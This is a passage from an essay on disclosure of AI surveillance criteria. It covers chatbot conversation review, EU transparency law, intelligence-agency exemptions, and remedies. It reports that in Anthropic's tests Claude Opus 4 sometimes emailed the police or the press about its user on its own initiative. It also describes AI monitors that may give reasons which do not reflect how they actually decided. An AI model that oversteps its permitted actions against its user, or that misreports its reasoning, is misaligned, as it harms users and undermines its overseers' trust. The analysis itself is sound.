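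A monitor could go wrong in the same way. It might flag a message partly because of the writer's dialect and then give a reason taken from the policy, which would look proper to the person reading the appeal. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning is more informative about how it reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without that reasoning. But deciding whether a short message contains a threat is usually easy for a model, so it can reach a verdict without relying on the reasons it writes down.

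Operators can test a model's stated reason for a decision instead of trusting it. If the stated reason for flagging a message is that it mentions a weapon, the operator can remove the weapon, run the message again, and see whether the flag disappears. If the message is in dialect, the operator can also keep the weapon and rewrite the message in standard English. Running each version many times would show how much each feature matters, and the operator could give the person concerned the result in a sentence or two. Such tests can miss features that nobody thought to vary, but they measure the model's behavior without relying on its explanations.

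### What AI companies say about reading chats

Users tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and grievances that they might not mention to a friend, and companies check some of these conversations for signs of danger.

In August 2025 OpenAI described part of its procedure for reviewing conversations in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. When its systems detect a user who is planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, because people's conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

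Someone with suicidal thoughts who expects the police to come may say nothing, and the statement about self-harm gives them a reason to keep talking. But three weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. OpenAI also planned to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and to treat them as under 18 when it was unsure. An adult could know both rules and still not know which one applied, because they could not see the estimate.

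The threshold for calling the police has also changed. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 after its systems flagged messages about gun violence, but did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The following February, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now refer such a case to the police. The change may save lives, but the police may also hear about more people who were only writing fiction or venting anger. Those users can adjust only if the company describes the new threshold as publicly as it described the old one.

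Anthropic has told users in its privacy policy that it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety systems give them for up to seven. Few companies that score people say how long they keep the scores. Users who read the policy still don't know what produces a high score, though, and may reasonably become more careful.

A model might also report someone without a written rule telling it to. In tests of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic published in May 2025, the model sometimes wrote to the police or the press when testers gave it access to email, put it in a scenario with serious wrongdoing by its user, and told it to act boldly. Anthropic said this could happen in settings with unusual freedom and unusual instructions, not in ordinary chats. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Ball interviewed, expects language models to make good informers. A user in a scenario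 like Anthropic's could not have looked up the criterion, because nobody had written one.

A chat service could cover all five objects in a short notice. The notice might explain that software checks every conversation for plans to hurt other people, that a trained employee reads what the software flags, and that the employee may close the account but calls the police only if an attack seems likely. It could also state how many times this happened last year, list subjects that never lead to a report, such as drug use or immigration status, and link to an appeal form. To test whether fuller disclosure removes the chilling effect of a brief warning, the company could show some users this notice and others a one-line warning, then compare how often each group asks about sensitive but lawful subjects.

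Companies already publish some counts of the cases they report. OpenAI reported about 75,000 cases to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025. Regular figures for police referrals over threats would help users judge how likely a referral is. Some people would probably find that they had greatly overestimated the risk, as some do with tax audits.

### What European law requires

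European Union law gives people more rights to this information than most legal systems do, but those rights are spread over several laws, and some are not yet in force.

The EU's AI Act bans *social scoring*, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Publishing the formula would not make a forbidden score legal, because the ban concerns how the score affects people. The ban probably doesn't cover a freelancing platform that ranks people for new jobs using a secret score based on their past jobs, because the setting is the same.

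The Act regulates the systems it calls high-risk instead of banning them. These include systems that decide on public benefits, monitor and evaluate workers, profile people in criminal investigations, or assess migrants for security risks, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act after the changes of July 2026. Those changes postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards companies need were late, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers keep up to date. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that Brussels mainly bought itself time (*A Frozen Clock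 and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system helped to make a decision that seriously affects their health, safety or rights. They can ask the organisation using the system what part it played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. The postponement does not list this article, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is judging them is postponed until sixteen months after that date, so many people may not know before then that they have something to ask about. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so an operator might argue that Article 86 covers nothing yet.

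The article is also weakly enforced. It is not among the provisions whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so each member state decides the penalty.

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stronger in one respect. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to rate her. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that an operator might tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, as in the weapon and dialect tests described above. A company that claims a trade secret must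 show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This right applies to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, the court had ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The right may still not apply if a caseworker really weighs the score against other evidence.

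Enforcing the right can take years. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them (Gore-Langton, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026). The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026), so the fine does little for a driver who needed to know the reason that week. The authority's deputy chair said drivers had lost their whole income "from one moment to the next". Uber says its process includes human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that it will appeal, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

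Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, or shows it to fewer people, because it breaks the law or the platform's terms must tell the user which rule the post broke, whether software was involved, and how to appeal, even if the user doesn't ask. This forbids most shadowbanning. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken the Act by making the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find without properly explaining why.

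The duty to give reasons probably would not have helped the imaginary campaigner whose posts with links reached few readers, because a platform that generally favors posts without links is making a ranking choice, not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. For ranking, the Act requires only that platforms describe the main factors in their terms of service. The quality of the reasons is another problem. Platforms also send their reasons to a public database, and when Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined more than 350 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms, they found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's.

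The broadest disclosure rules are in the Platform Work Directive, which covers couriers, drivers and others who get work through apps. A platform must tell workers that it uses automated systems, what kinds of data the systems use, and what kinds of decisions they make. It must also disclose the main factors behind those decisions and their relative importance, and announce in advance any changes that affect working conditions. Advance notice would have helped the freelancers whose scoring rules kept changing. Workers can also get explanations of decisions and ask for a human review, and only a person may suspend or dismiss them.

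In Simet and Bacciarelli's account, drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings. Under the directive, a driver could find out whether refusals affect ratings, and if they don't, could turn down an unsafe ride without that risk. If refusals do count, the driver is no safer than before, but a union knows which rule to fight. In 2020, before the directive, an Italian court ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

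All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania met it (Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The European Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times (2026), *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). Until they pass these laws, most couriers can't hold a platform to the directive's rules in court, because a directive binds governments and applies to companies only through national law.

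| Law | Existence | Data | Criteria | Consequences | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for fully automated decisions | Yes | Yes | How the person's own data affected the result | Yes | Yes, though explanations usually come on request |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Not specified | Main elements of a decision | Not specified | Explanation on request |
| Digital Services Act | In the terms of service | Not specified | The rule broken, and the main ranking factors | Yes | Yes, without a request |
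| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Main factors and their importance | Yes | Yes, with human review |

### The exemption for security agencies

These rules largely fail to cover the kinds of surveillance people fear most. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, so a private company working for an intelligence agency can be exempt too. Police work falls under a separate data protection law, which lets governments restrict what people may learn about their own files.

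In Britain, which is outside the EU, the public can find out little about how the intelligence agencies use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a report published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that the agencies can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on interception, has serious gaps. The group's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* explains that people cannot use freedom of information law to question the agencies. The group therefore relied on officials' speeches, what the police are known to do, and practice in other countries to infer that the agencies are probably using AI to map relationships, judge the mood of messages and predict people's movements.

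That shows what the agencies could do, but it is only indirect evidence of what they do. A group that spent a year on the question had to guess, so an ordinary person can't expect to learn whether a call to a cousin abroad matters to the agencies. Most people don't try to find out. Public awareness of the agencies' work is low, according to research that Computer Weekly reported in 2025, so most Britons probably don't change their behaviour. Those who do worry, such as activists and people with relatives in countries of interest, have no official information that could reassure them.

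British law has been moving towards wider exemptions. In June 2025 Parliament passed a data bill. Earlier that month, Statewatch and other campaign groups had warned that it would exempt the government and police from key data protection principles and weaken people's rights over automated decisions.

An agency could publicly rule out certain criteria, such as attending a lawful protest or worshipping at a particular mosque, without helping a spy. An independent commissioner could confirm each year that the agency had kept to this. If the agency refused to rule these criteria out, the public would learn that it might be using them.

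### Publish, audit or restrict

People who think secret criteria do harm disagree about the remedy. Some want operators to publish the criteria. Others would let operators keep them secret if an independent auditor can see them. A third group wants to limit the surveillance itself.

The argument for publishing the criteria is that people must know a rule to follow it, or to object to it if it is bad. Cofone and Strandburg add that gaming is a real danger only for a narrow range of criteria. Publication works well for a welfare office that checks income or a platform that forbids certain words. It works badly if the rule is long, changes every month or is encoded in a model's weights, and it doesn't help someone whose ordinary life matches the criteria.

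Audit is the natural compromise when criminals would exploit a published rule. An auditor with access to a language model can send it thousands of invented messages, vary the names and dialects, and measure the errors, which no claimant could do alone. But an audit reassures people only if they trust the auditor, and it does not tell them how to behave. British claimants found this when only a watchdog could discuss the details of the advances model. An audit also becomes outdated if the operator later changes models.

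In a July 2026 *Guardian* article, which Guillaud (2026) summarises in *La surveillance ou le progrès social*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jonathon Penney argue for restricting AI surveillance. They compare it to speed cameras that enforce every rule instead of one. They argue that people came to accept gay relationships and recreational cannabis, both once illegal and widely thought immoral, partly because others lived as they wished despite the law, and that the law changed later. In their view, a system that caught every breach would have stopped these changes early. They want governments to ban facial recognition, limit how long companies can keep data, and break up the alliances between states and technology firms.

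This objection would hold even if every rule were public and every decision correct, so disclosure cannot answer it. Ball makes the related point that critics of mass surveillance have mostly relied on the argument that it doesn't work, and may need new arguments once it does. Schneier and Penney's history is weaker evidence, because attitudes to gay relationships changed for many reasons, and police forces that could not see everything still ruined many lives.

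The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a narrower restriction in *Stop the Chill* (2026). It wants Congress to bar any police force that receives federal money from using AI to judge the mood or opinions in a whole population's posts. Its examples come from both sides of politics. In 2021 the US Postal Service tracked right-wing accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns, and in 2025 the immigration agency sought contractors to classify social media posts as positive, neutral or negative. Under the proposal, police could still follow up a specific threat. The proposal targets a criterion that would chill speech whether or not people knew about it.

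Supporters of restriction also fear that disclosure makes surveillance seem normal. People click through cookie notices without reading them, and they might do the same with a notice about AI monitoring, which would still give the operator a defence in court. Ball writes that after some initial outrage the world "largely shrugged" at Snowden's revelations, and that Londoners live among cameras much as before. But people who seem indifferent may have accepted the cameras, may have given up objecting, or may correctly believe that nobody is watching the footage.

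Disclosure also shows people what to restrict. Human Rights Watch had to reverse-engineer a police app before anyone could object that it flagged people for avoiding their own front doors. Published criteria that journalists, courts and legislators can examine give opponents of surveillance specific rules to challenge, whereas notices that individuals click through may normalise it.

An operator can combine these remedies in one system, because they suit different criteria. A chatbot company that looks for plans of violence could publish its policy, its threshold for calling the police and the number of referrals it makes each year. It could show its test messages and the model's mistakes only to an auditor, who would check them again after each update. It could also refuse to score users' political opinions, either for its own purposes or at a government's request.
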